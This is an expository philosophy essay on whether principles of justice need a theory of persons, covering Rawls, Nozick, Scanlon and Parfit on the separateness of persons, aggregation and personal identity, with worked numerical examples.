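# Does Justice Need a Theory of Persons? Conceptions of the Person in Arguments for Principles of Justice

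## What a theory of persons is and what it is asked to do for justice

A theory of justice is an account of who owes what to whom. In political philosophy it usually takes the form of principles of justice, which are rules for assigning rights, duties, benefits and burdens among the members of a society. Most such theories include a view of what persons are. Philosophers describe persons as separate from one another, as free and equal, as bearers of interests, or as agents with lives to lead, and they draw conclusions about fair shares from the description. Since the 1970s, philosophers have debated whether those conclusions actually depend on the description, largely because the American philosopher John Rawls gave the idea of the person an unusually prominent place in his theory of justice.

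The question comes up in ordinary policy disputes. Suppose a legislature must decide whether to spend a fixed sum on raising the state pension or topping up low wages. The typical pensioner is a former clerk who earned 40,000 a year for forty years and now lives on 12,000 a year. The typical low-paid worker is a young cleaner who can expect to earn about 20,000 a year for forty years and then draw the same pension. Both camps in the legislature think the money should go to whoever is worse off, but they disagree on the policy because they are comparing different stretches of time. This year the clerk is worse off, with 12,000 against the cleaner's 20,000. Over their whole lives, allowing twenty years of retirement each, the clerk receives 1.84 million and the cleaner 1.04 million.

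Besides a period of time, comparing people requires a measure of how well off they are. If the clerk has arthritis and pays for help that the cleaner does not need, equal incomes would not leave them equally well off. The cleaner may also be cheerful on very little and the clerk miserable on more. Income, needs and satisfaction can thus rank the same two people differently. It must also be settled who belongs in the comparison. A migrant may pay into the pension fund for six years and go home. A pensioner with advanced dementia may no longer understand what the money is for. If the legislature borrows, people not yet born will repay the debt. So a rule as simple as "help the worse off" already depends on some view of who counts, over what period, and by what measure a person's life goes well or badly.

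### Three things called a theory of persons

"Theory of the nature of persons" can mean a metaphysical theory, a psychological account or a normative conception, and much confusion comes from switching between these meanings.

A metaphysical theory of persons is an account of what kind of thing a person is and what makes someone the same person over time. Rawls (1985) sets out the standard problem of sameness in a note to "Justice as Fairness: Political not Metaphysical". Do two actions or states of mind at different times belong to one person because of continuity of memory, continuity of the body, or something else? And is the thing that endures an immaterial substance or a physical one? In the pension case, the question is whether the clerk at seventy-five is, in the full sense, the person who earned the salary at thirty-five. Most people would say she is, and that answer is a metaphysical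 claim.

A psychological account of human nature describes how people actually think, want and learn, including whether they save enough for old age or envy their neighbours, so evidence bears on it directly. Rawls draws on such an account in the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* (1999; first published 1971) when he discusses how children come to care about right and wrong. He describes two traditions. Empiricists from David Hume to Henry Sidgwick, and later social learning theorists, held that moral training uses praise, blame, reward and punishment to supply a motive the child lacks. Rousseau, Kant and the psychologist Jean Piaget held that moral feeling grows out of capacities the child already has, as the child learns to take up other people's standpoints. Rawls finds much that is sound in both, and he wants whatever account he uses to be true and to fit existing knowledge.

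A normative conception of the person is a view of the standing, powers and claims that others should treat persons as having. In a note to his 1985 article, Rawls classes every "conception of the person", in his sense of the phrase, as normative, and distinguishes it from "an account of human nature given by natural science or social theory". Such a conception may be legal, political, moral or even religious. Rawls's own begins from the everyday idea of persons as the basic units of thought, deliberation and responsibility. He regards persons as having two moral powers, a capacity for a sense of justice and a capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good (a view of what is worth having, doing and being in life).

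His remarks on slavery illustrate the difference. In a slave society, the law does not count slaves as sources of claims. Even a statute against maltreating them rests on the claims of slaveholders, or on general social interests that exclude those of the slaves. A slaveholder and an abolitionist could in principle agree on every biological and psychological fact about the people concerned (historically they often did not) and still disagree about their standing. The pension case is similar, though much less dramatic. One legislator regards citizens as responsible for planning their whole lives, and so thinks a well-paid clerk who saved nothing has a weak complaint. Another thinks the community owes people a decent standard of living at every age. A survey of saving habits might show that the first view is harsh in practice, but it could not on its own show which view is right.

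### Utilitarianism and Rawls's alternative

Much of the argument about persons and justice has grown out of the dispute between utilitarianism and the theory Rawls built to replace it, justice as fairness.

Utilitarianism is the view that the right arrangement is the one with the greatest total of benefits minus burdens, whoever receives them. In the classical version, which Rawls takes from Sidgwick, the benefit is the satisfaction of desire. Distribution matters only when it affects the total, as when extra money does more for a poor person than for a rich one, which it usually does. Utilitarians therefore have no objection in principle to taking liberty from a few if the many gain more than the few lose. Rawls acknowledges the utilitarian reply that under most conditions, at least in a reasonably advanced society, violating people's liberties does not produce the greatest total, so strict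 rules protecting liberty are good policy. But he wants a justification for basic rights that does not depend on whether they maximize the total.

Rawls's alternative consists of two principles. In the 1985 wording, the first gives each person an equal right to a fully adequate scheme of basic liberties, compatible with a similar scheme for everyone. These liberties include the vote, freedom of speech and conscience, and freedom from arbitrary arrest. The second principle permits social and economic inequalities only if they attach to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity and work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged members of society. Rawls calls the latter condition the difference principle. The liberties have priority, so a society that can secure them may not trade them away for higher incomes.

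An invented example shows how the difference principle departs from utilitarianism. Three economic systems each have two social positions, with equally many people in both. The first system gives everyone 10. The second gives 30 to people in the better-off position and 14 to those in the worse-off one, and the third gives them 60 and 12. If these numbers measured both satisfaction and shares of goods, a utilitarian would pick the third system, because one person from each position would together have 72, compared with 44 in the second and 20 in the first. A strict egalitarian would pick the first. The difference principle selects the second, because its worst-off people have 14, compared with 12 in the third and 10 in the first.

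Rawls limits both principles to what he calls the basic structure, meaning a society's main political, social and economic institutions. They apply to the design of a pension system, for example, but not to how two sisters split an inheritance. In the principles, "persons" means representative occupants of social positions. The principles do not cover someone dividing goods among needy people he knows by name, and Rawls warns that intuitions about such cases may be a poor guide to the design of a society.

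Rawls argues for his principles by imagining an original position, in which representatives must unanimously choose the principles that will regulate their society's institutions. Each tries to get the best terms available and takes no interest in how the others fare. A veil of ignorance keeps them from knowing whom they represent, as well as their social position, talents, particular aims, attitude to risk and generation. They do know general facts, including economic theory and the laws of psychology. Because they do not know anyone's aims, they try to secure primary goods, Rawls's term for the rights, liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and social bases of self-respect that he uses to compare people's shares.

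The veil keeps people from knowing their own circumstances, so they can't tailor the rules to their own case. A man who knew he was rich might find it rational to propose that taxes for welfare count as unjust, and a man who knew he was poor would most likely propose the opposite. Behind the veil, people also have no basis for bargaining, because they all have the same information and find the same arguments convincing. One representative picked at random can therefore stand for all of them.

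The agreement is hypothetical. Rawls thinks it still matters because the restrictions on the choice are ones people already accept as limits on fair argument, or could come to accept on reflection. Anyone can enter the original position at any time by arguing within those restrictions. Rawls thinks the representatives would prefer his two principles to utilitarianism, but the veil alone does not guarantee that result. As he notes, the economist John Harsanyi used a similar restriction on knowledge to develop a utilitarian theory.

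Rawls checks his description of the choice in two ways. The conditions on the choice should seem reasonable taken by themselves, and the resulting principles should fit judgments that people hold with confidence, such as that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust. Rawls thinks people are much less sure about the correct distribution of wealth, and there they may want the principles to guide them. When the principles clash with a firm judgment, one can either change the description of the choice or give up the judgment, and one goes back and forth until the conditions, principles and judgments fit together. Rawls calls that state reflective equilibrium, and a new case can upset it.

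The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes the method as a formal expression of standard practice in moral and political philosophy. Beliefs about persons can be part of the adjustment, so a philosopher may revise a principle because it fits badly with a view of persons, or revise the view because it leads to a principle that seems plainly unjust.

### Premise, application and check

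To say that justice "requires" a theory of persons can mean several things, and they differ a great deal in strength.

The most ambitious claim is that a theory of persons is a premise that entails principles of justice, or at least rules some out. Daniels (2010), in *Moral theory and the plasticity of persons*, describes an old tradition of this kind in moral philosophy, whose members assume that nobody can tell which moral theory is correct without first having a correct theory of human nature or, in the modern version, of the person. Rawls (1975), in *A Kantian Conception of Equality*, makes a similar but weaker claim. He writes that, fully articulated, "any conception of justice expresses a conception of the person", and that to accept the principles is also to accept an ideal of the person. Principles can express a conception of the person without being derived from it. For example,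 legislators might pass a pension rule that pays less to people who could have saved but did not. The rule treats those people as responsible for planning their lives, even if the legislators were thinking only about the deficit.

A theory of persons may instead be used to apply principles that have some other source. It had this role in the pension dispute, where both sides already accepted the principle. They lacked a rule of membership, a measure, and a unit of distribution. The unit is whatever receives the shares being compared, whether a whole life, a stage of a life, or a person at a moment. Utilitarians also need a rule of membership and a measure, because they must know whose satisfactions enter the total and what counts as satisfaction. Rawls takes a position on all these points. In the 1985 article, a person is someone who can be a fully cooperating member of society "over a complete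 life", and he applies the second principle to life prospects as seen from a social position. On this view, the cleaner is probably worse off than the clerk, whatever their incomes this year.

In a preface dated 1990, Rawls concedes that the first edition of A Theory of Justice left it unclear whether primary goods, his measure of advantage, depend only on the natural facts of human psychology or also on a moral conception of the person. He settles on the second view and defines primary goods as what persons need as free and equal citizens, as opposed to what they happen to prefer. The comparison therefore leaves out the clerk's misery and the cleaner's good cheer, because of a normative conception of the person rather than a new finding about what makes people happy. His rule of membership is more provisional. He assumes that citizens are born into their society and lead their whole lives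 there, and he sets aside permanent disabilities so severe that they prevent normal cooperation. These simplifications leave the cases of the migrant and the pensioner with dementia unresolved.

The last role of a theory of persons, now a psychological one, is to check whether people could live by principles that have already been chosen. Rawls's (2001) book *Justice as fairness* accordingly divides the argument from the original position into two stages. The representatives first choose principles while ignoring envy, spite, the will to dominate, submissiveness and any peculiar aversion to risk. Then they consider whether people who grew up under institutions built on those principles would acquire a sense of justice strong enough to withstand such attitudes. The principles must come first because how envious people are likely to be depends partly on the institutions they live under.

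*A Theory of Justice* gives an example of how a conception of justice can fail the check. Some readers have attributed to Jeremy Bentham both the principle of utility and the belief that, by a law of psychology, people pursue only self-interested ends. If both were true, nobody could want the greatest total utility for its own sake, and a legislator could at best arrange incentives so that selfish conduct produced it. Rawls counts such instability as a serious defect in a conception of justice, though not a decisive one. Effective policing would not cure it, since in the restatement he looks for a reasoned allegiance that people acquire by living under just institutions. A moralist may reject the check altogether, holding that human nature is too corrupt for justice and that this is no fault of the principles. Rawls allows that a moral conception can take that form, but he thinks a political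 one has to be practicable.

Critics have sometimes objected to one of these roles with arguments that apply to another. The philosopher R. B. Brandt objected that the argument from the original position rests on defective psychology. In the 1985 article, Rawls replies that the representatives are artificial figures whose motives he stipulates, so a psychological theory of how real people behave is not directly relevant to them, although it is relevant to whether the principles would be stable. The reply seems right about motives, but psychology still bears on the choice of principles, since the representatives know its general laws and can object to a principle on the ground that people would never come to act on it.

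Philosophers have given three main answers to the question of whether justice needs a theory of persons. Some hold that it needs a metaphysical theory, because whose gains can make up for whose losses depends partly on what a person is and what a person's survival through a life consists in. Others, including Rawls by 1985, hold that it needs only a normative conception, which citizens can share while disagreeing about the metaphysics. Still others hold that it needs neither, because convictions about needs, institutions and particular cases can support principles of justice without any prior view of persons. The answer can also depend on the role the theory is meant to play. Someone might deny that any principle of justice follows from metaphysics and still think that metaphysics is relevant to whether a legislature should consider a person's whole life or her present year.

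## The separateness of persons as an argument against adding up gains and losses

Persons are separate in that each has their own life to live. In the early 1970s, Rawls and two other American philosophers, Thomas Nagel and Robert Nozick, used this fact against utilitarianism. They objected that utilitarians treat a population like one large person, for whom a gain in one place makes up for a loss in another. If the objection succeeds, a fact about persons that almost nobody disputes rules out a family of principles of justice.

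### From one life to many

Rawls objects that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". He traces its appeal to the way people sensibly accept a loss now for a larger gain later, as when someone has a tooth out or gives up a summer to study for an exam. It is natural to think that a society may do likewise, and accept losses to some members for larger gains to others. Utilitarians have often imagined an impartial spectator who feels everyone's desires as if they were his own and then arranges things to satisfy as much desire as possible. Rawls thinks this procedure ignores the distinction between persons because it merges many people into one.

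The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person may accept a loss within their own life for the sake of a greater gain within it.
2. This is acceptable because the gain goes to the person who bore the loss, and so compensates them.
3. Different people are not parts of one life, so a gain to one does not compensate another.
4. Therefore the permission to trade losses for greater gains does not extend to losses and gains that fall on different people.

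Rawls also suggests, more generally, that "the correct regulative principle for anything depends on the nature of that thing". A society consists of many people with separate aims, so there is no reason to expect the right principle for one person to be right for a society. This is a good reason to be suspicious of applying one to the other, but it does not establish which principle to use instead. Rawls admits that even some form of utilitarianism remains open.

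The charge of merging people also fits only some utilitarians. In *Reasons and Persons*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) contrasts a spectator who imagines being all the people affected with a detached observer who imagines being none of them. The detached observer sees them as distinct people and may still think the largest total is best. Sidgwick, whom Rawls takes as his model utilitarian, regarded the separateness of persons as a deep truth. He thought this separateness made it rational for each person to aim at the best life for themselves, but he thought it equally rational to aim at the greatest happiness of everyone.

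Utilitarians have most reason to deny the second premise. The philosopher David Gauthier suggested that maximizing benefits across mankind would make sense only if mankind were a "super-person". Parfit points out that this assumes maximizing is acceptable within a life because of that life's unity. A utilitarian can reply that suffering is bad, that less of it is better, and that this is reason enough to reduce the total, in one life or in many. Parfit thinks this reply becomes more plausible on his reductionist view of what a person's survival consists in.

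Parfit uses a medical example to show that people's authority over their own lives cannot be the only reason why losses may be traded for gains within a life. Doctors treating an unconscious patient rightly choose the operation that will cause the least suffering overall, even if all of that suffering falls within one short period. The patient has not chosen anything, but nobody thinks the doctors are unfair to the patient by concentrating the suffering in that period.

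### Twenty-one people, or one

Suppose a council can move a noisy lorry depot from a street where twenty people live to a site beside a house where one woman lives alone. She would lose 10 units of well-being and each of the twenty would gain 1, so the move would produce a net gain of 10.

A utilitarian would move the depot if there is no better site and no hidden harm, such as other residents' fear that they will be next. The utilitarian would also move it if her loss were 19, but not if it were 21.

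Rawls's principles apply to a society's main institutions, so they would not settle where to put a single depot, but one can treat the example as a pattern of gains and losses that some economic system produces. Rawls would then need to know what kind of loss the woman suffers. If she lost a basic liberty, her neighbours' economic gains could not justify it. If her loss were economic, the answer under the difference principle would depend on how well off everyone was to begin with. Suppose that the units measure shares of goods as well as well-being, and that all twenty-one people start at 30. The change would leave her at 20 and the others at 31, so the worst-off position would fall from 30 to 20, and the difference principle would count against the change. If she instead started at 50 and the others at 20, she would end at 40 and they would end at 21, and the difference principle would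 favour the same gains and losses.

Nozick would ask whether anyone had violated the woman's rights. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he treats rights as side constraints, which limit what anyone may do to a person, whatever the goal. If she has a right to be free of the noise, the council may not override it for her neighbours' sake, whether she starts at 30 or at 50. The neighbours could still try to buy her agreement, and since they stand to gain 20 and she stands to lose 10, some price would probably leave everybody better off. If she suffered the same loss because her customers preferred a rival's shop, she would have no complaint of justice, since, as LibreTexts' *Anarchy State and Utopia (Robert Nozick)* explains, Nozick accepts whatever results from free exchange between consenting adults who started from just holdings.

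If all twenty-one effects fall within one life, much of the disagreement disappears. Suppose the woman can have an operation that makes one day worse by 10 units and each of the next twenty days better by 1. The utilitarian recommends the operation for the same reason as before. Rawls has no objection, because her life as a whole goes better by 10 and nobody else bears a loss. Nozick would let her choose the operation but would not let a surgeon force it on her, because he thinks even full compensation does not make it permissible to impose a loss on someone who refuses it.

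### Compensation and balancing

Parfit separates two claims that critics of utilitarianism tend to treat as one. The claim about compensation is that a benefit to someone else does not compensate the person who bears a burden. He regards this as undeniable, except when the benefit goes to someone that person loves. The objection to balancing is that mere benefits to other people cannot morally outweigh someone's burden. Parfit thinks one can deny this.

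Parfit distinguishes morally outweighing from factually outweighing. A benefit factually outweighs a burden if it is greater, and the clearest sign of this is that everyone would rather have both than neither, as long as they cared equally about all the parts of their lives. One burden morally outweighs another if people ought to relieve it even if that means leaving the other unrelieved. The word "mere" also matters, because Parfit accepts that the state can rightly tax the rich to help the poor, since distributive justice may require it. The objection to balancing denies only that the size of the benefit could justify the tax by itself.

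A gain can morally outweigh a loss without compensating for it, because compensation requires that the loser and the gainer be the same person and outweighing does not. Suppose a driver swerves to avoid a child and wrecks a stranger's parked bicycle. The child's survival does not compensate the cyclist, which is why someone ought to pay for a new bicycle. But the child's life plainly outweighs the bicycle, and the driver was right to swerve. A critic of utilitarianism can restrict the objection to serious burdens, as Parfit says critics often do. This version is more plausible, but the lack of compensation cannot explain the restriction, because the child's survival did not compensate the cyclist for a minor loss either.

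Getting from the first claim to the second requires a further moral premise. One candidate is that nobody may impose a loss on a person without compensating them. The bicycle case and much ordinary taxation count against this premise. Rawls could not accept it, because the difference principle may leave rich people with less than they would have had under another system, and the gains of the poor do not compensate the rich. A weaker candidate is that a larger total gain for other people is never enough to justify a person's loss. Rawls could accept that, but it is very close to the objection to balancing, and a utilitarian will ask why it is true.

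It is also unclear whose losses call for compensation. If the depot stays where it is, twenty people will go on sleeping badly, and nobody will compensate them. The woman has the stronger complaint if her loss matters more because it is larger, if the existing arrangement has some special standing, or if she has a right that her neighbours lack. Being a separate person does not by itself make her complaint stronger, since each of her neighbours is one too.

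The English philosopher R. M. Hare went further and denied that utilitarians fail to respect separate persons. In a passage that *Sacrifice and Separate Persons* (2005) quotes, he argues that being concerned for someone means seeking their good, so being equally concerned for everyone means giving equal weight to everyone's interests, which he says utilitarians do. A critic may reply that utilitarians value people only as interchangeable containers of well-being. The article *Separateness of Persons* responds with the analogy of someone who values each of several paintings for its own sake but might still sacrifice one to save the others, regretting the loss while thinking it worthwhile.

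This seems a fair answer to the charge of treating people as interchangeable. But the critics deny that giving everyone's interests equal weight is all that people owe one another, and the answer does not show that it is. The dispute is then about what equal concern requires, and both sides already agree that people are separate. Hirose (2013), in *Aggregation and the separateness of persons*, examines various interpretations of the separateness of persons and finds none that could justify rejecting adding up different people's gains and losses.

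### Two theories from one fact

Rawls and Nozick both rely on the separateness of persons to reject utilitarianism, but they disagree sharply about taxation. Nozick bases his side constraints on what he calls "the fact of our separate existences". The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2022) explains the idea by contrasting a person with a hammer, which exists only to help people do things. A person has their own life to live and is not there to serve anyone else's ends. Nozick infers that no moral balancing can take place between people and that "there is no justified sacrifice of some of us for others" (quoted in the study guide SuperSummary).

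Suppose a tax takes 30 units from a surgeon who has 100 and, after administrative costs, adds 1 unit to each of twenty porters who have 20 each. The utilitarian opposes the tax because the total falls by 10. The difference principle favours it, if no other system would do more for the porters, because it raises the lowest position from 20 to 21. Nozick opposes it because the state is taking what belongs to the surgeon without her consent. If the porters gained 5 each instead, the total would rise by 70 and the utilitarian would support the tax, but Nozick would still oppose it.

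Nozick turns the argument against Rawls's difference principle. Edward's *Summary of Robert Nozick's objections to John Rawls* describes this as the best known of the objections in the part of the book about how to divide the benefits of cooperation. The surgeon is a separate person too, and the porters' gains do not compensate her, just as the neighbours' sleep does not compensate the woman beside the depot. If Rawls's complaint about utilitarians were only that they impose uncompensated losses, it would apply to him as well.

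Rawls can reply that the surgeon has not lost anything that was already hers. He sees society as a scheme of cooperation whose members need fair terms for dividing what they produce together, and on this view she is entitled to whatever she earns under those terms, after tax. Nozick thinks entitlements come before any such terms. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains, he holds that people have rights before any social contract, and that these rights limit what both states and individuals may do. He needs a separate argument for such strong rights, and the idea that people own themselves is an important part of it.

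The surgeon and the porters are separate persons, but that does not show which of them is right about entitlements. *The Separateness of Persons and Liberal Theory* traces the disagreement to different views about which aspects of being a person matter morally. That seems right, and it means that the argument rests mostly on a normative conception of the person. Most animals also lead separate lives, a difficulty raised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*. If separateness were enough to ground side constraints, those constraints would protect hens too. Brink (2020), in *Consequentialism, the separateness of persons, and aggregation*, concludes that the separateness of persons raises the question of when people may add up gains and losses but does not settle it.

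### Justifiability to each person

A more promising way to fill the gap is to say that people owe each separate person a justification. Nagel observes that when interests conflict, no result can be fully acceptable to everyone, but one can at least consider each result from each person's point of view. *Separateness of Persons* connects his proposal with views that reject adding up entirely and try to improve the position of the worst-off. If all twenty-one people in the depot case start at 30, comparing their complaints one by one favours the woman, because she can complain of losing 10 and no neighbour can complain of missing a gain of more than 1.

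T. M. Scanlon, another American philosopher, built a general moral theory, contractualism, on a similar idea in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). On this theory, an act is wrong if any principle that permitted it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. A person may reject a principle only for reasons that concern individuals taken singly, so small benefits to many people do not combine into one large reason. Scanlon gives the example of Jones, a technician who has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. To save him from an hour of severe pain, the station would have to interrupt a football match that a great many people are enjoying. If there are enough viewers, a utilitarian must leave Jones in pain. Scanlon would interrupt the match, because no single viewer has an objection nearly as strong as Jones's.

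This is the kind of premise the separateness argument lacked, but it has two parts. The first is that everyone is entitled to a justification. A utilitarian might well agree, because the council could tell the woman beside the depot that it had counted her loss exactly as much as anyone else's. The second is that reasons belonging to different people do not combine, and only this part prevents the council from citing the total of gains and losses.

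Parfit (2003), in *Justifiability to each person*, attacks the second part, which he calls the Individualist Restriction. He thinks Scanlon is wrong to object to utilitarians' adding up benefits and burdens, because their mistake is to ignore how these are distributed. He develops the criticism with two medical cases in a later talk, *Improving Scanlon's Contractualism*. In one, Jack is 25 and will die at 30 without treatment, while some other patients of the same age will live to 70. Doctors can give Jack forty more years or give each of the others five more. Parfit finds it fairly plausible that they should treat Jack even if there are twenty or more others, and the restriction supports that answer.

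He then changes the case so that everyone will die at 30 without treatment. The doctors can give forty more years to Jack alone, or five more years each to Jack and a million other people. Comparing individuals one at a time still supports giving Jack the forty years, because the shared treatment would give him thirty-five fewer years, while treating him alone would give each of the others only five fewer. Parfit calls this conclusion clearly false. The shared treatment would produce over five million extra years and spread them among people who are just as badly off as Jack. Parfit would choose it even if there were only seven others, when both treatments would add forty years in total.

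The second case is a serious problem for the restriction. Jack's potential gain is the same in both cases, so if it seems right to favour him only in the first, the reason must be that he is worse off there than the other patients. Parfit therefore recommends dropping the restriction and giving people stronger claims the worse off they are.

In the depot case, suppose everyone starts at 30 and a unit lost below that level counts three times as much as a unit gained above it. The woman's loss then counts as 30 against the neighbours' 20, and the depot stays where it is. With forty neighbours, the gains would count as 40, and the council should move it. Priority for the worse off therefore gives her some protection, though the combined gains of enough neighbours could still outweigh her loss. Brink (1993) argues in *The separateness of persons, distributive norms, and moral theory* that a version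 of utilitarianism with this kind of priority is compatible with the separateness of persons.

Scanlon (2025) has since written, in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, that it was a mistake to bar adding up across people altogether. He considers a rescuer who can save either one stranger from a rising tide or five others on a different rock. His earlier method compared the one stranger's reason only with the strongest single reason among the five. Since the two reasons were equally strong, the number of people made no difference. He now thinks this method fails by contractualism's own standard, because it does not take everyone's reasons into account.

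His repair relies on the ordinary way one person's reasons add up. A father may want to stay late at work, while his wife wants help at home and his daughter wants him to hear her music practice. Each gives him a reason to go home, and together these may outweigh his reason to stay. Similarly, the stranger on the first rock has to consider the reasons of all five people on the other. One of these balances her own, and the remaining four make it unreasonable for her to reject a principle that requires the rescuer to save the five. Scanlon still holds that only an individual's own reason can be a ground for rejecting a principle. Many small reasons can make it unreasonable for somebody else to reject a principle, but they cannot together be a ground for rejecting one, because no single person has them all as personal reasons.

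The repair works well when the harms are equal. For unequal harms, as in the depot case, Scanlon says he knows of no satisfactory general account of when many smaller burdens outweigh a few greater ones. He thinks some small reasons do not count at all in certain decisions. For example, the viewers' enjoyment is irrelevant when Jones is in severe pain, but relevant when the station decides when to do routine maintenance. He accepts that whether a reason is relevant is, broadly speaking, a moral question. A contractualist of this kind can still refuse to let Jones suffer for a football match, but only by relying on moral judgments that do not follow from the separateness of Jones and the viewers.

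Scanlon also gives a reason, independent of compensation, for treating one life differently from many. If a rule required people to give up an organ whenever somebody else would benefit more from it, one person might reasonably accept that risk in return for a claim on other people's organs, and another might reasonably prefer to keep what they have. The first person's willingness does not show that they could reject a principle letting the second keep their organs, because that would take away an option the second has good reason to want. People have reason to want to make such choices for themselves. This explains quite well why a woman may choose a painful operation for herself when her neighbours may not choose a comparable loss for her, but not why doctors may choose such an operation for an unconscious patient. In that case, it does seem to matter that the person who suffers is the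 person who will recover.

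## Personal identity over time and the unit of fair shares

A patient who suffers in an operation and later recovers is the same person throughout, and this seems to be why the recovery can make up for the suffering. In *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), Parfit asks what it is to be the same person over time. He thinks most people have a false belief about this, and that giving it up should change their views about fair shares, both within a life and between lives. He expands the argument in *Reasons and Persons* and changes his mind on some points.

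### What a person's survival consists in

Reductionism about persons is the view that a person's existence over time consists only in physical and psychological connections, which involve a brain, a body and a series of related thoughts, experiences and actions. On this view, anyone who knew all about these would know everything there is to know about whether the person still exists. Parfit compares persons with nations. France exists, but its existence involves nothing more than its citizens living together in certain ways on its territory.

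Non-reductionists think that a person's existence involves something more than a brain, a body and experiences. Some believe that each person is an entity distinct from these, such as an immaterial soul. Others deny that there are such entities but still regard being the same person as a further fact, beyond any continuity of body and mind. Parfit suspects that most people are non-reductionists, even if they say otherwise, because they assume that any future person must either be them or be someone else.

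To undermine that assumption, Parfit begins with a club that meets regularly for several years and then stops. Later, some of its members start meeting again under the same name and rules. If the rules do not settle whether this is the same club, there may be no answer, even if we know everything that happened. Parfit thinks questions about people can be empty in the same way. He imagines a range of cases in which more and more of someone's cells are replaced with copies that resemble the originals less and less. At one end of the range the person clearly survives, and at the other end the person clearly does not. It is hard to believe that there is a precise point in between at which replacing one more cell would determine whether the person survives.

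Parfit also imagines that surgeons divide someone's brain and put each half into a new body, and that both resulting people remember the original life and carry on with its plans. They cannot both be the original person, because they are two people. But the original person is related to each of them in every psychological way that people care about in ordinary survival. Parfit concludes that identity is not what matters in survival.

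On his view, the relation that matters is psychological and has two parts. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention or keeping a character trait, and it comes in degrees. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. The retired clerk in the pension dispute may remember nothing of a particular day when she was thirty-five, and so have no direct memory link to it. But if on every day since then she remembered the previous day, she has continuity of memory with herself at thirty-five.

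A person who becomes a reductionist therefore comes to believe both that personal identity is a less deep fact than it seemed, because it involves less, and that the connections underlying it hold to different degrees. Parfit thinks both beliefs bear on morality. In one of his examples, a ninety-year-old winner of the Nobel Peace Prize confesses that at twenty he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl. He may now be so weakly connected to the young man he was that he no longer deserves punishment, much as a minor accomplice deserves less punishment than the main offender.

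### The Child's Burden

Parfit's main example about distribution is the Child's Burden, in which someone must decide whether to impose a hardship on a young child. The hardship would lead either to a greater benefit for this child in adult life or to a similar benefit for someone else, such as the child's younger brother.

Most people think it matters who would benefit. If the child does, the hardship is at least not unfair. Utilitarians can agree up to a point, since people usually find a burden easier to bear when they expect to gain from it. But if the child is too young to take comfort from the prospect, utilitarians will say that only the size of the benefit matters, while their opponents will say it is unfair to make one brother suffer for the other.

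The opponents rely on the fact that the child and the later adult are the same person. Non-reductionists consider this a deep fact, which holds as completely between the child and the adult as between the child today and the child tomorrow. Reductionists may give it less weight. Few memories, intentions or traits may connect a small child with a man of forty, and the child does not care what happens to that man. A reductionist might say that only his adult self, and not really the child, will benefit.

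It does not follow that the utilitarians are right. Reductionism makes the two versions of the case more alike, but if the relation between the child and the adult is rather like a relation between two people, one could conclude that the hardship is unfair in both versions or in neither.

Parfit uses the case to consider three explanations of why utilitarians ignore the boundaries between lives. Two are the criticisms already described, Rawls's that utilitarians merge people in their reasoning and Gauthier's that they treat mankind as a super-person. If either were correct, utilitarianism would rest on a mistake. Parfit himself suggests that utilitarians are reductionists. They may think each life is less unified than most people suppose, and so care less whether a benefit and a burden fall within the same life. This nearly reverses Gauthier's suggestion, because the utilitarian now thinks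 a person is no more than a group of connected events, rather than that a group is as unified as a person.

Parfit's explanation is historically doubtful, at least for Sidgwick. Parfit admits in a note to the 1973 paper that Sidgwick's view of personal identity is hard to judge, and that Sidgwick appears to reject a form of reductionism in one passage. The more important question is whether reductionism gives utilitarians a good reason for their view, whatever their actual reasons have been.

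### More scope and less weight

Parfit distinguishes two ways reductionism could affect distributive principles, which concern how people should share benefits and burdens. It could give them more scope, so that they apply within a life as well as between lives. It could also give them less weight, so that fairness counts for less against a larger total benefit.

The difference between them is easier to see with numbers. Ann and Ben each live through two periods, and their society can choose among three schemes. The figures measure how well each person fares in each period.

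| Scheme | Ann, periods 1 and 2 | Ben, periods 1 and 2 | Total | Worst-off life | Worst-off moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 2 | 2, 10 | 24 | 12 | 2 |
| B | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| C | 10, 10 | 3, 3 | 26 | 6 | 3 |

A utilitarian chooses Scheme C, which has the greatest total, 26. Someone who favours the worst-off life chooses Scheme A, in which both lives contain 12. Someone who favours the worst-off moment chooses Scheme B, in which nobody ever falls below 5. The people who choose A and B both want to make the worst-off unit as well off as possible, and they disagree only about whether that unit is a life or a moment. The utilitarian does not need to choose a unit, because the four numbers in each scheme have the same sum however they are grouped.

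Under Scheme A, Ann may complain in the second period that she has only 2 while Ben has 10. Her society can reply that she had 10 earlier. This reply assumes that the earlier 10 compensates her now, which a reductionist who thinks Ann has changed a great deal may doubt. That doubt affects scope and leads away from utilitarianism, towards Scheme B.

Giving distributive principles less weight can lead the society back to the utilitarian choice. Suppose it treats moments as the unit but gives bad moments only limited priority, so that each unit up to 5 in any period counts double. Scheme B then scores 40 and Scheme C scores 42, so the society should choose C, as the utilitarian would. If units up to 5 count triple, B scores 60 and C scores 58, so it should choose B. Parfit can therefore say that reductionism widens the scope of distributive principles and still gives utilitarians some support,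 since the wider scope hardly matters if the principles lose enough weight.

Parfit argues for the loss of weight by comparing who receives a benefit with when it comes. Hardly anyone thinks the timing of a benefit matters in itself. Utilitarians think the same about who receives it, and Parfit considers this more plausible if a person is nothing more than a series of connected events. Suppose that aid workers can relieve the suffering of only one of two people. They would do more good for the first, but the second suffered more in the past. Someone who believes in equality between whole lives may tell them to help the second. But if the choice were between two nations, few people would let more suffering occur now to even out the nations' histories over several centuries. A reductionist who thinks a life is like a nation's history may therefore tell the aid workers to relieve as much suffering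 as they can.

The comparison also affects the argument from compensation. If it matters less whether the loser and the gainer are the same person, the lack of compensation is a weaker reason against imposing losses on some people to benefit others.

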